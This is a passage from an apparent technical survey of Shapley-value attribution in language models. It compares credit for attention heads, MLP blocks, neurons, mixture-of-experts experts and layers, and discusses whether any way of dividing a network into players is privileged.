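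A second gradient method, relevance patching, gave the same contrast, with reuse of 78.4% and 4.5% and specificity of 5.4 and 26.8 points. But at the coarser grain, changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

### The effect of mixing heads with MLP blocks

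The coarser list ranks single heads alongside MLP blocks of thousands of neurons, and the blocks take many of the top places. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up 28 of the 700 parts, or 4%. On addition, all 28 were among the top 70 parts for the average prompt. Gemma 2 2B has 26 blocks and 208 heads, and its top 24 parts for addition contained an average of 23.7 blocks and 0.3 heads. If the top parts for two tasks each include 24 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 22 blocks whatever the tasks are, which accounts for much of the overlap between tasks in this model.

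In the Llama and Qwen models, an MLP block's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, so the block's gradient estimate equals the sum of its neurons' estimates, with no Shapley-style gap. The choice between blocks and neurons matters because of the selection that follows. A block in Llama-3.2-3B is selected on the combined score of its 8,192 neurons, and selecting it adds all of them to the circuit.

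Ablating the coarser circuits also removes much more of the model than ablating the neuron circuits. The 24 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B's addition circuit contain about 221,000 neurons, or 92% of the total, while the model's neuron circuits contain 2,242 on average, less than 1%. Removing nearly all the MLP blocks would probably damage performance on any task, so the coarser circuits' low specificity is partly a result of their size. A fairer comparison would ablate the same number of neurons at both grains. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and composition, but no such set exists for the addition circuit, because only two MLP blocks remain outside it.

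Coarse parts can still be specific to a task. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that were in the circuit for addition but not in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. No other task gave such a clear result.

They also tried a third list of parts for Gemma 2 2B, made up of features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to extract from the model. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for heads and blocks. Removing a task's own features lowered accuracy on it by an extra 28.3% of its normal level, almost the same as the 29.7% for neurons. Features and neurons are different kinds of parts, but both are small, which suggests that size matters more here than kind.

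### Averaging, summing and merging experts

Dixit and colleagues calculated layer scores for Mixtral-8x7B from Shapley values, treating the model's 256 experts, eight in each of 32 layers, as the players. They excluded the experts' outputs one after another in 1,000 random orders and measured performance on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. They then averaged the credits of the eight experts in each layer. By this measure, the earliest layers mattered for every kind of task, while the middle layers mattered for arithmetic but contributed little to recalling capitals.

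Each layer in Mixtral has eight experts, so a layer's average credit is one eighth of the sum of its experts' credits, and ranking the layers by average or by sum gives the same order. The order might differ in a model whose layers have different numbers of experts, because adding idle experts to a layer lowers its average but leaves its sum unchanged. Mixtral's layer averages also add up to only one eighth of the network's performance.

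Merged credit is a different quantity. The earlier bottleneck network has one unit that is always necessary and a layer of eight experts. The table shows the layer's scores in three versions of this network.

| Experts the layer needs | Average credit | Member sum | Merged credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1/9 | 8/9 | 1/2 |
| One particular expert | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any one of the eight | 1/72 | 1/9 | 1/2 |

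The merged credit is the same in all three versions, but the average is eight times as high in the first row as in the last. A low average could mean that a layer has little effect, that one expert accounts for all of its effect, or that its experts can replace one another.

One layer in Mixtral resembles the second row. The second of the 32 layers had by far the highest average credit per expert, but almost all of its credit belonged to one expert. Removing that expert alone lowered the model's average accuracy, which was 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven together made no significant difference. The layer's average is therefore only about an eighth of that expert's credit.

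The removal results show that the other seven experts are dispensable while the dominant expert is intact, but those seven might partly replace it when it is missing. Dixit and colleagues don't report removing all eight, which would help to settle this. If accuracy fell further than it did after removing the dominant expert alone, the other seven would be partly making up for its loss. If the seven never affected performance in any combination, merging only this layer's experts into one part would give that part the same credit as the dominant expert.

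They did remove larger groups of experts, chosen by their credit for arithmetic, and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the full model scored about 65%. Removing the expert with the lowest credit raised accuracy slightly, but removing the lowest five reduced it by 4% on average. Removing the lowest 70 reduced it by 14%, about as much as removing a single expert with high credit. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The credits clearly separate important experts from unimportant ones, but each result is the effect of a single group ablation, not a merged credit.

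Calculating merged credits for the layers would take much less time than the original analysis, which ran for just under nine days on one graphics processor. With 32 players instead of 256, each order requires an eighth as many scores, so 1,000 orders should take little more than a day.

An expert is made up of channels, and a score for the whole expert can hide differences among them. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) compares the rise in loss after removing an entire expert with scores for its channels. In some experts, nearly 40% of the channels carried negligible information, while in others the information was spread much more evenly. The rise in loss did not distinguish the two kinds, although the first kind can lose many more channels than the second.

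### Scores that do not measure performance

Interactions among attention heads would be direct evidence about the gap if they were measured by their effect on performance. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) estimates dividends for pairs and triples of heads in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama without ablating anything. For each of 500 maths problems, it records where each head attends most strongly. It scores a set of heads by the joint entropy of these records, which measures how much their combined pattern varies from problem to problem.

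A head can get high credit when the game measures entropy and low credit when it measures performance, or the reverse. A head that always attends to the first word has zero entropy, so it is a null player in the entropy game even if the model fails without it. A head with highly varied attention can get a large credit in that game even if later layers don't use its output.

Restricting each game to one layer causes a second problem, because a group's gap depends on its interactions with parts outside it. When the group is a whole layer, those parts are all in other layers, and Bouchaffra's game can't measure the interactions because none of its sets includes heads from two layers. A smaller group leaves some of its layer's heads outside, so the game can measure its interactions with them, but its gap would be a difference in entropy.

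The reported dividends also have problems. A pair's dividend is usually defined as its joint entropy minus the two heads' separate entropies, which is negative when the heads overlap. Bouchaffra reverses the sign and adds half of the result to each head's score. A head that duplicates others therefore gains credit, whereas the overlap would lower its Shapley value in the entropy game.

In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads had a value of about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest entropy that 500 examples can produce. If each example produces a unique record in every head, any two heads will appear perfectly dependent, however differently they attend. Bouchaffra interprets the uniform values as redundancy, but they may reflect only the number of examples.

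The same ceiling could explain the results for GPT-2. If two heads in a triple are at the ceiling and the third is below it, the triple's dividend and the third head's pair dividends all equal the third head's entropy in magnitude. Bouchaffra reports a dividend of −5.403 for one triple and about 5.4 for the pairs with the lowest dividends. The negative dividends for triples are therefore weak evidence of a three-way interaction, even in attention patterns.

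The scores are somewhat useful for choosing which heads to remove. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. When Bouchaffra removed fewer than about 12% of the heads, random removal sometimes did better.

*SHAPE* (2026) also scores experts without ablation. It records which experts a model activates together on a task, estimates from this how useful each combination is, and divides that value equally among the experts in the combination. The paper presents the result as an approximation for choosing which experts to prune, not as an exact Shapley value. Because the method never observes the model without a given expert, it can't measure how much that expert contributes to performance.

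### Shapley values for whole layers

In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat each layer of a language model as a player and ablate it by removing it outright. They score a pruned model's performance by dividing the original model's perplexity by the pruned model's, so a score of 1 means perplexity is unchanged. They measure this score for a sample of layer combinations, train a small network to predict it for any other combination, and estimate each layer's credit from the predictions.

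These estimates include the small network's errors as well as sampling error. They also depend on which combinations Ding and colleagues sample. A Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, but they sample from a chosen set of sizes. If that set leaves out heavily pruned models, the estimates approximate a different average of marginal contributions.

One of their tests shows that the effects of removing single layers can point to the wrong pair to remove. Removing layer 27 or layer 10 alone did the least damage, followed by layer 11. But removing layers 27 and 10 together gave a perplexity of 15.454, while removing layers 10 and 11 gave a lower one, 15.428. Retesting all the remaining layers after removing layer 27 didn't find the better pair, because layer 10 was still the least damaging to remove next. The difference in perplexity is less than 0.2%, so this example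 shows that layers interact but not that the interaction matters much.

The benefit was larger when more layers were removed. After removing 12 layers from LLaMA-2-7B, Ding and colleagues reached a perplexity of 38.1 on Wikipedia text, compared with 58.1 for SLEB, a method that removes redundant layers one at a time. With only three layers removed, SLEB did slightly better (14.2 versus 14.7). Both methods choose individual layers, and neither calculates a merged credit for a block of layers.

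*TACTICL* (2026) gives exact Shapley values for the layers of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. It measured every possible combination of layers, so the values have no error from sampling combinations. When it ablated a layer by replacing it with something simpler, the first three layers appeared safe to compress and layer 11 did not. When it deleted layers instead, losing the first layer did the most harm. The players were the same layers in both cases, so the reversal comes entirely from the kind of ablation.

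### The missing comparison between two grains

Measuring the gap directly requires Shapley values for a group and for its members in the same game. *All for 1-Bit* comes closest to this in a language model, because it estimates Shapley values for layers and then for the modules inside each layer. It measures the complete model's loss to value the layers, but to value the modules it degrades those in one layer and measures how much that layer's output changes in direction and size. These are different games, because a module can distort its layer's output a great deal without affecting the model's predictions.

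The second stage also departs from the Shapley value. If degrading another module reduces the distortion, the method keeps the earlier, higher figure so that no module receives negative credit. A module's contribution then depends on the order in which modules were degraded, not only on which ones were.

The layer scores and the module scores were both useful for deciding how much capacity each part should keep. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using the layer scores lowered perplexity from 30.47 to 25.52, and adding the module scores lowered it to 24.21. These improvements don't test whether the layer scores agree with the module scores.

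Other studies cover more than one grain but do not supply a merged credit and a member sum from the same game.

| Study | Score of the coarser part | Score of the finer part |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra | Rise in loss after ablating a group of neurons | Individual effect of a neuron, possibly a gradient estimate |
| Li and Subramani | Gradient estimate for a head or MLP block | Gradient estimate for a neuron |
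| Dixit and colleagues | Average Shapley value of a layer's experts | Shapley value of an expert |
| *All for 1-Bit* | Estimated Shapley value of a layer, from the model's loss | Shapley-style score of a module, from its layer's output |
| *Circuit Fingerprints* | A head's own score | Shapley value of a channel within that score |

*Matryoshka attribution* also applies one method to parts of different sizes. The method learns an order in which to keep parts so that circuits of every size preserve the model's behaviour. Adding the same constant to every score would leave this order unchanged but change the total for any group, so adding up the scores of a group's members doesn't give a meaningful score for the group.

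No published study appears to have calculated Shapley values for the same measure of performance at two nested levels of a language model, such as heads and the layers that contain them. The typical size and sign of the gap between levels in such models are therefore unknown.

Some existing data would allow this calculation. *TACTICL* has a score for every combination of layers in its model of tabular data, which is enough to find the merged credit of any block of layers. Yavuz's 4,096 scores for 12 neurons in the language model Qwen3-0.6B would give the merged credit for any grouping of those neurons. But the rest of that network stayed intact, so the result would not show how the neurons' interactions change when other parts of the model are missing.

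## Whether one way of dividing a network is the right one

If one way of dividing a network into players were better justified than the others, a researcher could report credits for that division and treat the rest as approximations. It would then matter less that the credit a group receives as a single player can differ from the sum of its members' separate credits, because at most one of the two figures would be right.

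### The smallest units

One proposal is to divide the network into its smallest units and credit any larger part with the sum of its units' Shapley values, as the Faithful Group Shapley Value does for groups of data points. Smaller parts can also be more informative. Li and Subramani's circuits of neurons were much more specific to a task than their circuits of heads and blocks. But researchers have several candidates for the smallest unit, and a unit of one kind can contain parts of several units of another.

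Individual weights are the smallest parts of a network, but different weights can produce the same computation. In the basic design, an attention head compares a query W_Q x with a key W_K y by taking their dot product. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M, and W_K by the transpose of M's inverse, leaves every comparison unchanged. But it changes the individual weights, so the credit assigned to each weight can change too.

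Neurons are a more stable choice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that control whether Llama 3.1 8B continues a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. About 200 MLP neurons were enough. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb when everything outside the set was fixed at its average, and lost nearly all of it when the set was ablated. Sets of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

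That comparison depended on how Arora and colleagues scored the units. When they used integrated gradients, an older method, they needed somewhat more neurons than features, but a newer method closed the gap. Finding a small set of neurons also doesn't show that each neuron is a single unit of function, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether the features they learn are canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to divide further. The researcher chooses an autoencoder's dictionary size, which is the number of features it can learn. A broad feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, a known difficulty called feature splitting. For example, one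 feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Larger dictionaries can also combine features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have one feature for each colour and each shape, six in all, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the nine combinations because it penalises the autoencoder for activating many features at once.

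The two dictionaries assign different credit. Suppose the network handles a blue square correctly only if the colour feature, the shape feature and one other component are all intact. With the small dictionary, the colour and shape features receive 1/3 each, or 2/3 together. With the larger dictionary, the "blue square" feature receives 1/2.

On that input, the larger dictionary merges two players into one. But over many inputs, neither dictionary is a coarser version of the other, because removing "blue" also affects blue circles, while removing "blue square" does not. A list that refines both dictionaries would need 18 parts, one for the colour and one for the shape in each of the nine combinations. Those parts are smaller than either dictionary's features, but there is no better reason to consider them the network's basic units.

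Leask and colleagues found that a dictionary of features for GPT-2 small can be incomplete and that its features can be divided further. They compared a dictionary of 768 features with one of 1,536 and found 657 features in the larger one without a close match in the smaller, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction of the model's activations, so it had been missing information.

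Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the features of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the features, so the evidence that many features are compounds is stronger than the evidence for these particular parts. The researchers leave open whether canonical units exist and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

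*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's weights instead of its activations. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. It trains the subcomponents so that few of them matter on any one input and any combination of the others can be removed without affecting the output.

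This requirement discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow versions, each for a few inputs, because any idle versions left switched on would distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. When they increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which learn features that imitate an MLP block's computation, used nearly all their available features at each dictionary size.

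A stable count is an advantage, but the subcomponents don't fit inside the usual parts. Most subcomponents of the query and key matrices have weight in every attention head of their layer, so dividing the network into subcomponents is neither finer nor coarser than dividing it into heads. A common refinement of the two divisions would treat each subcomponent's share of each head as a separate player.

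The choice of subcomponents also depends on assumptions about what counts as simple, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled general measure of simplicity. The model also can't always do without the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. A short search for harmful combinations of them found some that changed the model's predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83 from the original, but a search 16 times as long found combinations that raised the divergence to 40.2.

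An unimportant subcomponent might not be a null player even if robustness were perfect. The method tests only combinations that include all the important subcomponents, whereas the Shapley value also depends on combinations that leave some of them out. If either of two parts is enough to produce the right output, the method could class one as important and the other as unimportant, even though each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

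### Credit that does not depend on coordinates

Another argument favours merged credit for parts that researchers can describe equally well in more than one way. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, illustrate it with the inputs to a credit-scoring model. Input x₁ counts payments less than three months overdue, x₂ counts payments more than three months overdue, and x₃ measures income. The model's output is

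f = σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃),

where σ(t) = eᵗ/(1 + eᵗ) is close to 0 when t is well below zero and close to 1 when t is well above it. The applicant's values are (0, 40, 20), and removing an input sets it to 0.

Another analyst might record the total number of overdue payments, x₁ + x₂, and the number more than three months overdue, x₂. The model then becomes σ(−10 + first count + second count + x₃), and the same applicant's values are (40, 40, 20). Chen and colleagues print these values as (20, 20, 20), but the credits are almost the same with either set. The table gives the approximate output for each combination of inputs.

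| Inputs present | Output with original counts | Output with rewritten counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First count only | 0 | 1 |
| Second count only | 1 | 1 |
| Both counts | 1 | 1 |
| Income, with or without either count | 1 | 1 |

With the original counts, the first count is a null player and receives 0. The second count and income can each produce the output alone, so each receives 1/2, and the member sum for the two counts is 1/2. With the rewritten counts, any one of the three inputs can produce the output alone, so each receives 1/3 and the member sum rises to 2/3.

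The merged credit of the two counts stays at 1/2, because the quotient game uses only the rows in which both are present or both are absent. The gap therefore changes from 0 to −1/6 even though the model and the applicant are the same. Chen and colleagues show that merged credit is unaffected by any reversible rewriting within the group.

In another of their examples, making an applicant riskier lowers the member sum. The model's output is σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), and x₁ and x₂ form a group. When x₁ rises from 2 to 4 and the other inputs stay at 2, the member sum falls from 4/3 to 7/6, while the merged credit stays at 1.

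These results count against summing the members' Shapley values, but merging is not the only alternative. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs in a straight line from their baseline to their actual values and credits each input with its share of the resulting change in output. In the first example, the two counts supply 80 of the 100 points by which the sum inside σ rises, so they receive about 0.8 in either set of coordinates. This agreement holds for linear rewritings, but not for every nonlinear one. In a different model, Chen and colleagues replaced one input with its ratio to another, and the group's total under integrated gradients changed from about 0.58 to 0.49.

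The same reasoning applies to directions in a layer when matrices both write the signal and read it. In a transformer's residual stream, a researcher could rotate the coordinates, adjust every matrix that writes to the stream and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. If the normalisation steps treat all directions alike, the model's behaviour doesn't change. The Shapley values of individual coordinates can change, and so can their sum, but the credit for the whole stream at that point, treated as a single part, stays the same if the researcher also rotates the replacement values.

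MLP neurons are different, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's activation separately, so mixing the neurons' coordinates would generally change what the block computes. The MLP's output is a vector in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special role. Arora and colleagues suggest that this difference is why they needed about 100 times as many output coordinates as neuron activations to reproduce a behaviour.

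Attention heads are an intermediate case. A researcher can mix the coordinates of the values within one head and adjust its output matrix to keep the head's output the same, but generally can't mix two heads this way because each attends to positions differently. If credit shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates, that is a reason to credit a head's values as a whole instead of coordinate by coordinate.

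The argument can rule out divisions that are too fine, but it can't choose among the coarser ones, because a whole layer, or the whole network treated as a single player, passes the same test. For inputs, Chen and colleagues recommend grouping features that share a unit of measurement and describe the same characteristic if there is no single reasonable way to record them. An analyst knows that two counts both describe late payments, but has no comparable knowledge about most directions in a layer.

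### Natural modules

A network might also contain modules, groups of components that belong together because of how they work. Dividends allow two precise definitions of a module. In the first, every interaction that involves any member of the module involves all of them. In the second, no interaction joins the module's members to components outside it.

Zheng and colleagues use the first definition for groups of input variables. One measure is the share of a group's interaction strength that comes from interactions containing the whole group. In BERT-large, this share was 0.74 for "mesmerizing performances" in one sentence about a film, but only 0.43 for "rivaling blair" in another, a group that splits the name "Blair Witch".

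Merging components that work only together loses no information about performance, because ablating part of the group has the same effect as ablating all of it. But the definition doesn't always select one division. If a network needs all three components a, b and c, each possible pair gets a perfect score, but the pairs overlap, so a partition can contain at most one of them. Each pair also has a gap of −1/6, because the third component takes part in the same interaction.

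Isolation is more closely related to the gap. When a group is merged on its own, only interactions between at least two members and at least one outsider contribute to the gap, and each contributes less than the size of its dividend. If the sizes of these dividends add up to 0.01, the gap must be smaller than 0.01. For example, suppose neurons a and b together add 10 to performance, and another 0.3 when c is also intact. Merging a and b lowers their combined credit by only 0.05, from 10.2 to 10.15.

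A boundary is therefore good if few dividends cross it and those that do are small. Many or large crossing dividends are a less reliable sign of a bad boundary, because large dividends of opposite sign can cancel, as they do in the bottleneck network that needs any five of its nine units.

Requiring modules to be perfectly isolated gives a unique finest division. Two components are linked if they share an interaction with a nonzero dividend, and each connected set of components is a module. Each module's total credit is then the same whether it counts as one player or many. This is the strongest case for treating one list of parts as privileged, because the game itself determines the division.

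Even a tiny interaction is enough to join two modules. In the three-unit network, x interacts with both y and z, so the only isolated module is the entire network. A large trained model may well have the same problem. A researcher could ignore dividends below some threshold, but different thresholds can give different modules. Even a precise threshold applies only to one performance measure and one method of ablation.

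Experiments on small groups of neurons show how much the choice of measure can matter. Yavuz asked three small language models questions with an intermediate step, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons with the values they had on a question about the main character reversed the model's preference between the two answers in 28 of 32 cases.

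In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets of the 12 neurons with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference, so the 12 did not form a single indispensable unit. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak and 4 of the 13 where it was strong, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results.

However, the neurons' effects on the margin between the two answers were roughly additive, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs clearly interacted. If the effects were exactly additive, every neuron would be an isolated module under this measure, but the same neurons would interact strongly under a measure that records only whether the preference has reversed. Yavuz concludes that whether a group looks unique depends on the threshold, the margin and the neurons selected for testing.

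Some methods search for modules without measuring interactions. Miroshnikov and colleagues group a model's inputs by their statistical dependence, producing a tree of nested groups. The chosen strength of dependence determines which partition the tree gives. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to matter at the same time, with a setting that controls group size. Either approach would require less computation than estimating dividends if applied to a network's neurons. But two neurons can be active together and still contribute separately to performance, so the resulting groups need not have small gaps.

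### Scores that can be reproduced

A researcher might instead divide the network into the smallest parts whose scores agree across repeated measurements. A score that changes with the sample of prompts is of little use, even if the part is a natural unit. In Mishra's reasoning model, for example, scores became reproducible for groups of about 100 neurons.

But this grain depends on the precision of the measurements as well as on the network. Mishra describes the result as a statement about where the measurement floor sits. More data or more precise arithmetic could lower that floor without changing the model. If the errors are independent, measuring an effect a tenth as large with the same relative precision takes about 100 times as many prompts, so the "right" group size would depend partly on the researcher's budget.

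A reproducible effect doesn't show that the members of a group belong together. A group of 100 neurons chosen at random could have a large, repeatable effect even if the neurons were unrelated.

A single neuron can also have a reproducible effect that reveals little about the task. Reproducibility makes a measurement more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the parts being measured match the network's working parts. When Yavuz zeroed neurons in Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities, the same neuron had the largest effect on all 10 questions, on the same questions with the answer options swapped, and on 10 new questions. Yet this neuron belonged to the group of 12 whose effect almost vanished under resampling, so there was no evidence that it carried information about any particular capital.

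### Credit relative to a list of players

The remaining possibility is that no list of players is uniquely correct. On this relational view, a component has credit only relative to a list of players, just as an object has a speed only relative to something else. A statement such as "this head receives 1/3 of the credit" is incomplete unless it also specifies how the rest of the network is divided, the performance measure, and the method of ablation.

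On the relational view, v and the list of parts together determine the Shapley values, so credit isn't arbitrary. When one division of the network subdivides another, the credits for both can also come from the same scores, which makes them consistent descriptions of one game. But on this view it makes no sense to ask which description gives a component its true share.

Many people who calculate credit want to learn something about a component itself, such as whether it is the most important head in the network. Under the relational view, credit is less suited to this purpose, because a head's rank can change when a researcher splits or merges other parts. Two studies that use different lists of parts can also disagree without either being wrong. Their results are hard to combine unless the lists have a common refinement and someone has measured the scores for it.

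A purpose can still favour one list over another. For pruning, it makes sense to choose players that an engineer can remove. Mishra prunes whole attention heads partly because this suits the hardware better than removing scattered weights. Someone who wants to edit a model may prefer subcomponents, because Bushnaq and colleagues changed a model's predictions of emoticons by altering a single subcomponent. These are good reasons for choosing a list, but they depend on what the researcher intends to do, and the same network can be both pruned and edited.

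Reporting credit at several levels of detail lets readers see how the choice of parts affects it. A report can give a layer's merged credit beside the sum of its heads' credits, so that any difference is clear. In the three-head network that works with any two heads, a pair's merged credit of 1 shows that the third head is unnecessary when the pair is intact, which can't be seen from the individual credits.

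Reporting credit at several levels of detail still means choosing among partitions. Even 12 neurons can be partitioned in 4,213,597 ways, so a report on a larger network can include only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Miroshnikov and colleagues keep the number manageable by using a tree that includes only nested partitions, but another tree would give other groups. A report that moves from neurons to heads to layers would also miss groups that cross layers, such as a circuit.

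Even the credits from every possible partition would not be enough to reconstruct how the network works. The three-head network that needs every head and the one that works with any one head are duals, so their Shapley values match under every partition, even though ablating one head destroys performance only in the first. Telling them apart requires some of the underlying scores v(S) as well as the credits.
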